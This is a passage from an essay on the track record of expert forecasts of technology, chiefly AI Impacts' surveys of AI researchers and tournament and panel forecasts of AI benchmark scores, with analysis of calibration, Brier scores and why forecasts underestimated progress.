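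Physicists' expertise misled them about superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough. They took a theory from 1957 to mean that no material could superconduct above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and the next year a related one did so above 90 kelvin. A physicist who trusted the theory would have given superconductivity at 90 kelvin a very low probability.

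Physicists mostly came to think nuclear weapons plausible from about 1939, according to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*. Physicists surveyed in 1935 would probably not have predicted the bomb, while those surveyed in 1941 might have expected it within a few years.

### Wright's fifty years and Fermi's ten percent

Writers who doubt that experts can foresee breakthroughs usually rely on anecdotes. Two famous ones appear in both the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on why nothing will clearly warn us of advanced AI. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", and less than four years later he oversaw the first one.

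In *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), Michael Aird examines how much these stories prove. We know of Wright's remark from a speech he gave in 1908. He may have misremembered it, or embellished it to make the achievement sound greater. He may also have said it in frustration, without meaning it as a forecast. Even if he meant it, it was a private comment made during years of work, so it is weak evidence about the forecasts that experts publish.

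Fermi's case has a better source, but the probability he gave changes how to interpret it. When someone asked what he meant by a remote possibility, he said "ten percent". His colleague Isidor Rabi objected that ten percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Aird points out that Fermi may have been well calibrated, and that this may have been the one time in ten. If the events Fermi put at 10% really happened half the time, the chain reaction would have been five times as likely as under perfect calibration. Its success would therefore be moderate evidence that he was poorly calibrated, if someone had picked this forecast at random.

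Aird's most important objection is that Ord and Yudkowsky chose their cases to show that experts can be badly wrong. If experts had made 1,000 confident statements about future technology and 99% of them were right, there would still be ten wrong ones to quote. Aird concludes that finding four such cases is almost as likely if experts are right 99% of the time as if they are right 1% of the time.

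Some readers thought Aird was too lenient. One commented that Fermi still thought a chain reaction unlikely four years before he produced one, so he must have lacked most of the information he needed, whatever number he gave. The same reader argued that an expert who says "remote possibility" will mislead people even if he privately means 10%. Both points are fair, but they concern how hard the question was and how badly Fermi expressed his answer. A calibrated expert can lack most of the evidence on a hard question and still give a sensible probability.

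Ord's conclusion holds despite the criticism because it is modest. He says that confident denials by eminent scientists are a reason to be sceptical about a technology, but not to bet our lives against it. Aird agrees. A few failures are enough to support this conclusion, though too few to show how often experts miss a breakthrough.

The two anecdotes are also about when a technology first arrived, which is different from whether a trend jumped. The Wrights' aircraft flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of a fast ocean liner. Grace estimates that even if it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Someone could therefore have been wrong by decades about the date of the first flight and still been right that transatlantic travel would not suddenly speed up in 1903.

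### What it would take to measure calibration on jumps

To find out whether experts are calibrated about jumps, researchers would need forecasts recorded before the outcomes were known. Each forecast would need a quantity, a deadline, a threshold for how large a departure from the trend counts as a jump, and a probability. Researchers would have to include every forecast made under the same rule, including predictions of jumps that never happened, and compare the forecasts with a simple base rate.

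The biggest obstacle is the number of forecasts needed. At AI Impacts' average rate, all 38 trends would produce about 0.4 large, robust jumps in a decade. To expect even ten such jumps in a decade, researchers would have to follow about 1,000 trends, and probably more, because the rate comes from trends picked for their jumps. Smaller jumps are more common and would give results sooner, but they are often harder to tell from noise.

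Existing records are far from sufficient to show how well experts predict sudden jumps in technology. AI Impacts measured departures from trends but did not collect probabilities that experts had stated beforehand. The forecasts in older collections were mostly about whether a technology would exist by a certain year, and a forecaster who did well on those questions may have no skill at predicting a break in a trend.

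## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

Since 2016, AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about the dates and probabilities of future advances, and some of the dates they gave have now passed.

### How the 2016 survey worked

For the first survey, AI Impacts and its collaborators invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that 352 people responded. They answered questions about human-level AI and about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry as well as a person, creating a top-forty song and winning the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. The survey defined a milestone as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in less than a year if it chose to.

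The survey had two versions of these questions. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents estimated how many years it would take until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years version, they estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys' methods explains that each respondent gets one version at random and keeps it throughout. Both versions ask for points on the same curve of probability over time, so the two groups' answers should roughly agree.

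### Nine milestones expected, ten reached

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) compared the median answers with what had happened by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Levermore allowed a year for a laboratory to turn a feasible milestone into a public result, so he scored the forecasts for the first five and a half years. He used only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the earliest date in the other version was 2026.

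Levermore estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the 32 milestones to happen by then, and he judged that ten had. The table groups the milestones by the probability that the median answers implied.

| Probability within 5.5 years | Milestones | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

Levermore's calibration curve plots these shares against the stated probabilities. The match looks good, but Levermore warns that there are only seven milestones at the 50% mark and one at the 90% mark.

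He first reported a Brier score of 0.19, then corrected it to 0.21 after readers disputed some of his verdicts. To calculate it, he rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the researchers had given. If they gave a milestone a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, for example, he counted it as 10%. He raised forecasts below 10% to that figure. This puts 24 milestones at 10%, six of which happened, seven at 50% and one at 90%:

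B = (18 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 = 0.21

Levermore thinks the rounding unfairly penalises the researchers, but it makes little difference to the score. Drawing a straight line between the stated years and reading off the probability at five and a half years gives 0.22.

The researchers' score of 0.21 is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But someone who knew only that ten of the 32 milestones would happen, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody knew that rate in 2016, so the researchers deserve some credit for matching that score. They also had some idea of which milestones would come first. When Levermore randomly shuffled their forecasts among the milestones once, the score worsened to 0.31. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, still clearly worse than 0.21.

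Levermore also tested whether the researchers were too optimistic or too pessimistic overall. He calculates that they would have scored 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected each to come 1.5 times sooner. The differences between these scores and the actual one depend partly on his rounding. With probabilities read off a straight line, the scores are about 0.23 and 0.25, compared with 0.22 for the actual forecasts. The researchers' timing was about right on average, but this test could hardly have detected a moderate bias.

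### Disputed milestones

Levermore called his verdicts somewhat subjective and was 90% confident that the true number of milestones reached was between 7 and 15. His readers disagreed with several of the verdicts.

Levermore first counted StarCraft II as won by AI. He changed his verdict after a reader pointed out that the program AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of human players but not the very best. He also first rejected the claim that a machine could explain its moves in a game, then accepted it after watching ChatGPT do so in Scrabble. The StarCraft change did not affect the score, because a 50% forecast incurs the same penalty whether or not the event happens. The change on explaining moves raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

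Four more milestones at the 10% mark were open to dispute. One reader thought that ChatGPT already translated as well as a bilingual person, but Levermore disagreed, partly because three bilingual friends told him they still did better. Several readers thought the high-school essay milestone had been reached, but he found no essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had earned high marks. He counted speech transcription as solved because of OpenAI's Whisper model, although readers doubted that it could match a typical person in a noisy room. A researcher at AI Impacts objected to the Python milestone, which required a system to write sorting code from a description and a few examples, because language models had already seen such code in training.

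The score would have been 0.26 if Levermore had accepted both of the milestones he rejected, and 0.16 if he had rejected both of the ones he accepted. A different judge could therefore have made the researchers look well informed or worse than someone who always says 50%.

Some milestones may also have been feasible without anyone reaching them. The researchers gave AI a 90% chance of beating people at the game Angry Birds within six years. It had not done so by 2023, which Levermore attributes mostly to a lack of serious attempts. The forecast may still have been right, because the survey asked only whether a milestone would be feasible, but Levermore could only check what laboratories had done in public.

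### The moving date for human-level AI

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost identical questions. Each time, it asked about high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the latest results, gives the year by which the researchers collectively saw a 50% chance of it.

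| Survey | Respondents | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The largest shift came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was released. Over those 14 months, researchers also moved their forecasts for 21 of the 32 milestones to earlier dates (Felton, 2024, *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*). The date for an AI-written bestseller moved from after 2050 to shortly before 2030.

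The samples differed slightly between surveys. AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences in 2016 and 2022, but from six publication venues in the later surveys. For the latest one, it emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses in December 2024, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. It published the results 21 months later, in September 2026. Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

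Nobody can score the forecasts of human-level AI yet, but the revisions give some evidence of their quality. If forecasters already take all the evidence into account, their next revision should be as likely to move the date later as earlier. These researchers moved their date earlier three times in a row, which suggests that they were slow to learn from AI's progress. Three revisions are too few to establish this, and the first moved the date by only two years.

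### How wording changes the answer

In the 2016 survey, respondents asked when the chance of human-level AI would reach 50% gave a median answer of 40 years, while those asked how likely it was within 40 years gave a median of 30%. For AI writing a top-forty song, respondents answered ten years when asked when the chance would reach 50%, but 27.5% when asked for the chance within ten years. Levermore compared the two kinds of question for ten milestones and found that asking for the chance within a fixed number of years implied later dates for five, the same dates for three and earlier dates for two.

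A 50% forecast that human-level AI will arrive within the 40 years has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not it arrives. A 30% forecast has a squared error of 0.49 if it arrives and 0.09 if it does not. The same experts could therefore look too cautious or well calibrated depending on which version someone scores, and Levermore scored only one.

The difference is far larger when the question is about jobs. In the 2024 survey, the date for a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. This gap is hard to explain, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, although differences in definitions and phrasing may contribute. The date for occupations has also been less stable.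 *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that it moved 48 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2164 to 2116, while the date for tasks moved 13 years.

A less demanding definition of human-level AI can also lead to an earlier forecast. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median date for a 50% chance was 2040, two decades earlier than in the 2016 survey. The respondents also differed. Many of those in the earlier survey had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on general AI, some of which Müller and Bostrom had organised.

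The same answers can produce different dates, depending on how researchers combine them. Researchers first fit a curve to each person's three answers and then merge the curves, and both steps require judgement (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Levermore gives the 2016 survey's date as 2056 instead of 2061, and 2056 matches the median answer of 40 years in the fixed-probabilities version. AI Impacts keeps its questions nearly constant and includes both versions each time, so the change from one survey to the next is more reliable than any single date.

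### A major mathematical problem by 2054

In the 2024 survey, researchers also estimated when AI would solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The median estimate was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

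In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI claimed that an AI system had solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem is to prove either that a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or that it can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed.

Nobody had formally validated the solution by 24 October 2026, when Todd wrote that validation could take several years. He thinks the system seems to have solved the problem, but we should not treat the forecast as proven wrong until mathematicians have checked the argument.

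Results other than Navier–Stokes may also support the case. The Washington Post reports that OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an internal model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture, and by October the company was claiming solutions to hundreds of other open problems. If any of these results is comparable in importance to solving a Millennium problem, the researchers' median date was about 28 years too late. That comparison is a matter of judgement, as with Levermore's milestones.

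Researchers who gave a median of 2054 could still have seen some chance of an early solution. If the chance is the same every year and the cumulative chance reaches 50% after 30 years, the chance of a solution in the first 21 months is about 4%. Even a confirmed solution would therefore not prove on its own that the researchers were poorly calibrated.

Other forecasters expected AI to solve such a problem sooner, but none of their dates was close to 2026. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one, which is easier than solving one alone. The question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), on the forecasting site Metaculus, is stricter. The AI has to work independently and the proof has to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so a correct proof from 2026 would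 not count until it was published. In June 2026, the median date among 17 forecasters was still December 2035. Todd himself had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few who predicted the recent progress in mathematics. Schmidt made that forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

### Too late on language, too early on games

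The researchers surveyed in 2016 were roughly calibrated overall because their errors in opposite directions cancelled out. By Levermore's final verdicts, six milestones happened although the researchers had given each less than a 50% chance. Four of these involved writing code, answering questions or explaining a game, and the other two were transcribing speech and making video from a photograph. Four milestones did not happen although the researchers had given each at least a 50% chance. Three were games (StarCraft, Angry Birds and learning Atari games within 20 minutes of play) and the fourth was folding laundry. Levermore concluded that AI had advanced faster than the experts expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

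Researchers surveyed in 2022 still underestimated language models, even though GPT-3 had been out for two years. They expected AI to need years before it could write a high-school history essay or answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months, and describes this as part of a persistent pattern of underestimating AI. The pattern is clear for language, but the 2016 forecasts for games and robots overestimated progress.

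Researchers were also pessimistic about mathematics in the first survey, in 2016. Their median forecast gave AI an even chance of winning the Putnam competition within 35 years. For producing and proving theorems good enough for the top journals, it gave a 10% chance within ten years and an even chance within 50. If OpenAI's claims hold up, these forecasts were decades too late on the hardest mathematics, and the researchers' forecasts for answering questions and writing code were years too late.

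The surveys therefore support trusting these researchers on roughly how many milestones AI will reach in five years, but much less on which ones. Even the evidence on the number of milestones comes from a single set of 32 related questions, several with disputed answers. The researchers made their largest errors in predicting what language models would be able to do, so their overall calibration is little help in predicting the gains from the next tenfold increase in scale. They also gave only dates for the milestones, so an early arrival could mean that a model gained more from scale than they expected, or that developers scaled up sooner than expected.

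## Tournament and panel forecasts of AI benchmarks, 2021 to 2026

The surveys of AI researchers asked when milestones would arrive, and people later disagreed about whether some had. Benchmark forecasts leave less room for dispute, because they predict the best score on a named test by a named day, and anyone can compare that with the actual result. Several groups have made such forecasts since 2021, and most expected language models to improve more slowly than they did. This does not show that they underestimated the effect of scale, because benchmark scores also depend on much else.

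### Steinhardt's contests

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 participants predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics contests. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The other two test computer vision.

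| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters gave full probability distributions, and the results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside their 90% ranges. If the four questions were independent, calibrated forecasters would see two or more results fall outside those ranges only about 5% of the time. Progress was faster than forecast on MATH and MMLU but slower on altered images.

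The timing of one release made the miss on MATH look worse. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the Minerva model raised the best score from 7% to 50% on the day the question closed. If Minerva had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of far too low. But the forecasters had also predicted 21% for June 2023 and 52% for June 2025, so a single model had covered nearly four years of expected progress.

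The contest may have contributed to the error. Prizes averaged about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a good record, who used software without that limit. They gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% even by 2026. AI researchers would probably have done no better. Steinhardt, an AI researcher himself, had found the forecast of 52% for 2025 surprisingly high.

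In July 2022, after this surprise, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 along with his reasons. The best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. Metaculus forecasters did slightly better than him. Hypermind's forecasters missed again on MMLU, where their median was 72.5% and the result fell far outside their range. Steinhardt had pointed out at the time that combining the strengths of two existing models should be enough to reach about 74%. Two questions are too few to rank forecasters, but they show that some people could give sensible ranges once they had seen how fast the scores could rise.

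Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters were biased towards expecting faster progress than occurred. That analysis predates the large forecasting errors on MATH and MMLU.

### AI and climate technology in the 2022 tournament

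The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts from June to October 2022. Superforecasters are selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments and are usually not specialists in the subject. Participants earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that helped others forecast better. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups discussed their disagreements for four months, but neither materially changed the other's views.

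By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI results. Three are benchmark scores for 2024, on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts. The fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems achieved this in July 2025. The table treats each result as having happened and adds the squared errors.

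| Result | Superforecasters | Squared error | Experts | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25.0% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Brier score | | 0.82 | | 0.58 |

Both scores are much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, but that comparison is too harsh. The forecasters did not choose these yes-or-no questions. They gave distributions, and the thresholds come from what AI systems later achieved. Suppose that the published probabilities are for doing at least that well. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster doesn't know where in their distribution the result will fall, so this probability is equally likely to be any number p between 0 and 1. The expected squared error is then

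∫₀¹ (1 − p)² dp = 1/3

A fairer benchmark is therefore about 0.33. The experts were still clearly worse than that, and the superforecasters were much worse.

The superforecasters underestimated progress partly because they were slow to take account of Minerva. According to Steinhardt, the 95th percentile of their forecasts for MATH in 2024 was 55% in the first stage of the tournament, only five points above the record Minerva had just set. They raised their forecasts in later stages, but not by enough.

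Both groups made the opposite error on climate technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove much more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

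These errors are as serious as those on AI. The forecasts for carbon capture were too high by factors of 32 and 60. Older energy forecasts, by contrast, mostly underestimated how fast the costs of solar power, wind power and batteries would fall. Green hydrogen and carbon capture may have fallen short of the forecasts because they need large plants, which take years to finance and build, while one new model can raise a benchmark score as soon as it is released.

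In both AI and climate, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The superforecasters expected too little progress on AI and too much on climate, so the results from one field alone would give a misleading picture of how they forecast technology. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant.

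The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The typical individual, whether expert or superforecaster, beat neither rule. Using the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

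That result is a serious challenge to expert judgement, though it depends on the mix of questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules predict both well. The result does not show that a trend line would have predicted the AI scores. In mid-2022, MATH scores had recently risen from 7% to 50% in a single jump, so the forecast would have depended on whether someone extended the line from before the jump or after it.

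### Panels and surveys on 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the same institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

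Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, gives a best score of 53% by the end of that year. The institute's figure of 33% is for the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The benchmark's problems change over time, and Todd does not say which ones his figure covers, so both figures may be correct, and the difference between them does not measure progress. Scores could also fall again if later problems are harder. But both figures are more than twice what the median expert expected for 2026, so the forecast looks too low.

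Forecasts were similarly wrong for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which he describes as more bullish than most of the panel. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 for science and math* reports a score of 40.3% on the benchmark's first three difficulty tiers, with the model allowed to run Python code. Todd puts the best score at 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

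Most forecasters also expected METR's time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it got there in April. Todd did better, forecasting six hours by the end of the year, which he thinks is still on track. A forecaster wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that their mid-January forecast for the 50% horizon already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

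Forecasters did better in a survey by AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends. The 421 respondents, many of them junior AI professionals, predicted where five benchmarks would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. The table's starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3 model, which the survey's reference figures omitted for the first few weeks.

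| Benchmark | Task | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

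The forecasts were almost exactly right for two benchmarks, too low for two and too high for one. These respondents were unusual, because half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Respondents who expected human-level AI later did slightly better on the questions, although the difference was not statistically significant.

The forecasters did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

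The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. It described month by month how AI might progress to superhuman systems by the end of 2027. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), scored its early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, so the assessment is not independent. They gave each measure a pace, where 1 means as fast as in the scenario. They found an overall pace of about 0.65 and revised it to about 0.75 in July 2026, after more data came in. At that pace, developments that take a year in the scenario take about 16 months in reality.

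The biggest shortfall was in software engineering. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%. The AI Digest respondents were also too optimistic about this benchmark. Faulty problems in the benchmark may have held scores down. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the *AI 2027* scenario.

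Progress on time horizons has been only 0.66 times as fast as the graph published with *AI 2027* predicted, but that graph was drawn incorrectly. Progress has been 1.04 times as fast as the trajectory that the model should have produced, which would make the forecast almost exactly right.

Todd compared these and other forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public did worst. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. The outcomes of three of his own five formal forecasts fell within his ranges, and the other two forecasts were much too slow.

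The scorecard is useful because it brings together forecasts recorded in advance, but one participant selected them. Todd also recognises revenue as an exception, because his forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Superforecasters predicted $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the same date, and the two had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment yet.

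### The parts of a dated forecast

Anyone who predicts a benchmark score for a given year is making several guesses at once. They have to guess how much developers will spend on training, how much computing power the money will buy, how much training methods will improve and what post-training will add. Only then does the return to scale come in, meaning how much ability rises with each tenfold increase in training compute. In simplified form,

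gain in ability = b × log₁₀(growth in compute × growth in efficiency) + gain from post-training

Here b is the return to scale. Growth in efficiency is the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed for a given result.

Suppose that a forecaster correctly believes that b, the return to scale, is 10 points on some index of ability. They expect compute to triple over two years, efficiency to double and post-training to add 2 points, so they predict a gain of 9.8 points. Instead, compute grows tenfold, efficiency triples and post-training adds 6 points. The actual gain is 20.8 points, more than twice the forecast, even though the forecaster was right about b. A forecaster who is badly wrong about b can also predict the score correctly if an error about spending offsets the first one.

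The 2022 tournament shows that mistakes about the other parts can be large. Its participants also predicted the cost of the largest AI training run by the end of 2024. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports a median of $35 million for the superforecasters and $60 million for the experts. The superforecasters' median was below Epoch AI's estimate for 2023, which was already $60 million.

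They also expected spending to grow slowly. The table converts the growth rates that Hadshar derived into the time needed for a tenfold increase.

| Source of the estimate | Growth in spending per year | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 6.4% to 11% | 22 to 37 |
| Experts | 5.7% to 19.5% | 13 to 42 |
| Epoch AI, from past trends | 34% to 91.4% | 3.5 to 8 |

Hadshar calculated these rates from forecasts for 2024 and 2050, so the participants may have expected fast growth in the next few years and then a long plateau. Cheaper hardware would also let compute grow faster than spending. But someone who expects spending to take decades to grow tenfold will predict slow progress even if they are right about what the tenfold increase would achieve.

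The forecasters' reasons for caution were mostly about money and data. Training costs seemed to have stayed at around $10 million for several years, technology companies were cutting budgets, and some participants thought that developers would run out of text. One team expected GPT-4 not to be much larger than Chinchilla, an earlier DeepMind model. A few participants also argued that companies were reaching diminishing returns, so some of the error may have been about scale.

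The superforecasters were also cautious about efficiency. They expected better methods to cut the compute needed for an image-recognition task by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.6 a year. Epoch AI's range for language and vision methods was about 1.6 to 4.5 a year. The two measures differ, but the gap compounds. Over two years, a factor of 1.4 a year roughly doubles efficiency, while a factor of 3 raises it ninefold.

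Steinhardt has tried to break down an actual gain in this way. He attributes the rise on MATH between 2022 and 2023 to the following changes from Minerva to a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained further on mathematics:

| Change | Effect on MATH score |
|---|---|
| Larger model | +5 points |
| More training data | +2 points |
| Better balance between model size and data | +4 points |
| Training on correct step-by-step solutions | +8 points |
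| Less additional training on mathematical text | −1 point |
| Total | +18 points |

By this estimate, only 7 of the 18 points came directly from a larger model and more data. These figures are guesses, since OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the amount of data, and the effects may not simply add up. They are still more useful than the total alone, because Steinhardt had written down beforehand what he expected for several of these changes. He had foreseen most of the sources of improvement but forgot that a larger model would also get more data. The final score was close to the middle of his forecast, so it would not have revealed this omission on its own.

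GPT-4 set the record on MMLU without any extra training for the test. Steinhardt attributes the gain primarily to scaling up, and thinks he slightly underestimated how much that would help. GPT-4's MMLU result is therefore stronger evidence about the effect of scale than its result on the other benchmark.

The forecasting errors of 2025 are weak evidence that scale improved models more than forecasters expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote in February 2026 that they thought no leading company had yet conducted a training run substantially larger than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. If so, models passed the LEAP forecasts for mathematics and programming without another tenfold increase in the largest training run. Better methods, more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before each answer are more likely explanations. However, companies disclose little about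 training compute, and Lifland and Kokotajlo call their uncertainty extremely wide.

Todd also explains his misses in terms of calendar time. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last. He often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. A forecaster can make that mistake without any view on what ten times more compute would do.

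### Why the misses come together

Many of the beaten forecasts failed for the same reasons, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent failures would. GPT-5.2 alone exceeded the panel's expectations on both LiveCodeBench Pro and FrontierMath. Epoch AI finds that scores on the AI Digest survey's benchmarks are closely correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying ability.

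Forecasters also share assumptions. Someone who expects progress to return to its 2023 pace will underestimate progress in mathematics, programming and time horizons. Forecasters read each other's work too, and at least one participant in the 2022 tournament cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning against underestimating progress.

This changes how much the four AI results from the tournament prove. The superforecasters gave them an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. For a calibrated forecaster, the average over many such results would be 50%. If the four results were independent, the chance of an average as low as the superforecasters' would be

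(4 × 0.097)⁴ / 4! ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. For the experts it would be about 4%. If one common cause determined all four, they would count as a single result, and the chances would be about 10% and 25%. The truth is somewhere between these extremes. The evidence against the superforecasters is therefore fairly strong, but it falls well short of what four separate failures would provide, and the evidence against the experts may be weak.

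The common reason forecasts were too low in 2025 seems to be that forecasters expected a slower climb, not that they missed one sudden leap. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 144.6 at the end of March 2025 to 158.6 in early March 2026, in eight steps of at most 2.8 points each. Each new model added to the gap between the forecasts and the results.

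### Why a rise from 2% to 4% can equal one from 10% to 20%

Some forecasters also misread benchmark scores. Todd writes that he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large an advance as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had been inclined to compare it with a rise from 10% to 12%.

Both of the larger advances double the number of problems solved. The S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index leads to nearly the same answer. Turning its formula around gives the gain in ability that a rise in the score from s₁ to s₂ implies:

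gain in ability = (1/α) × [ln(s₂ / (1 − s₂)) − ln(s₁ / (1 − s₁))]

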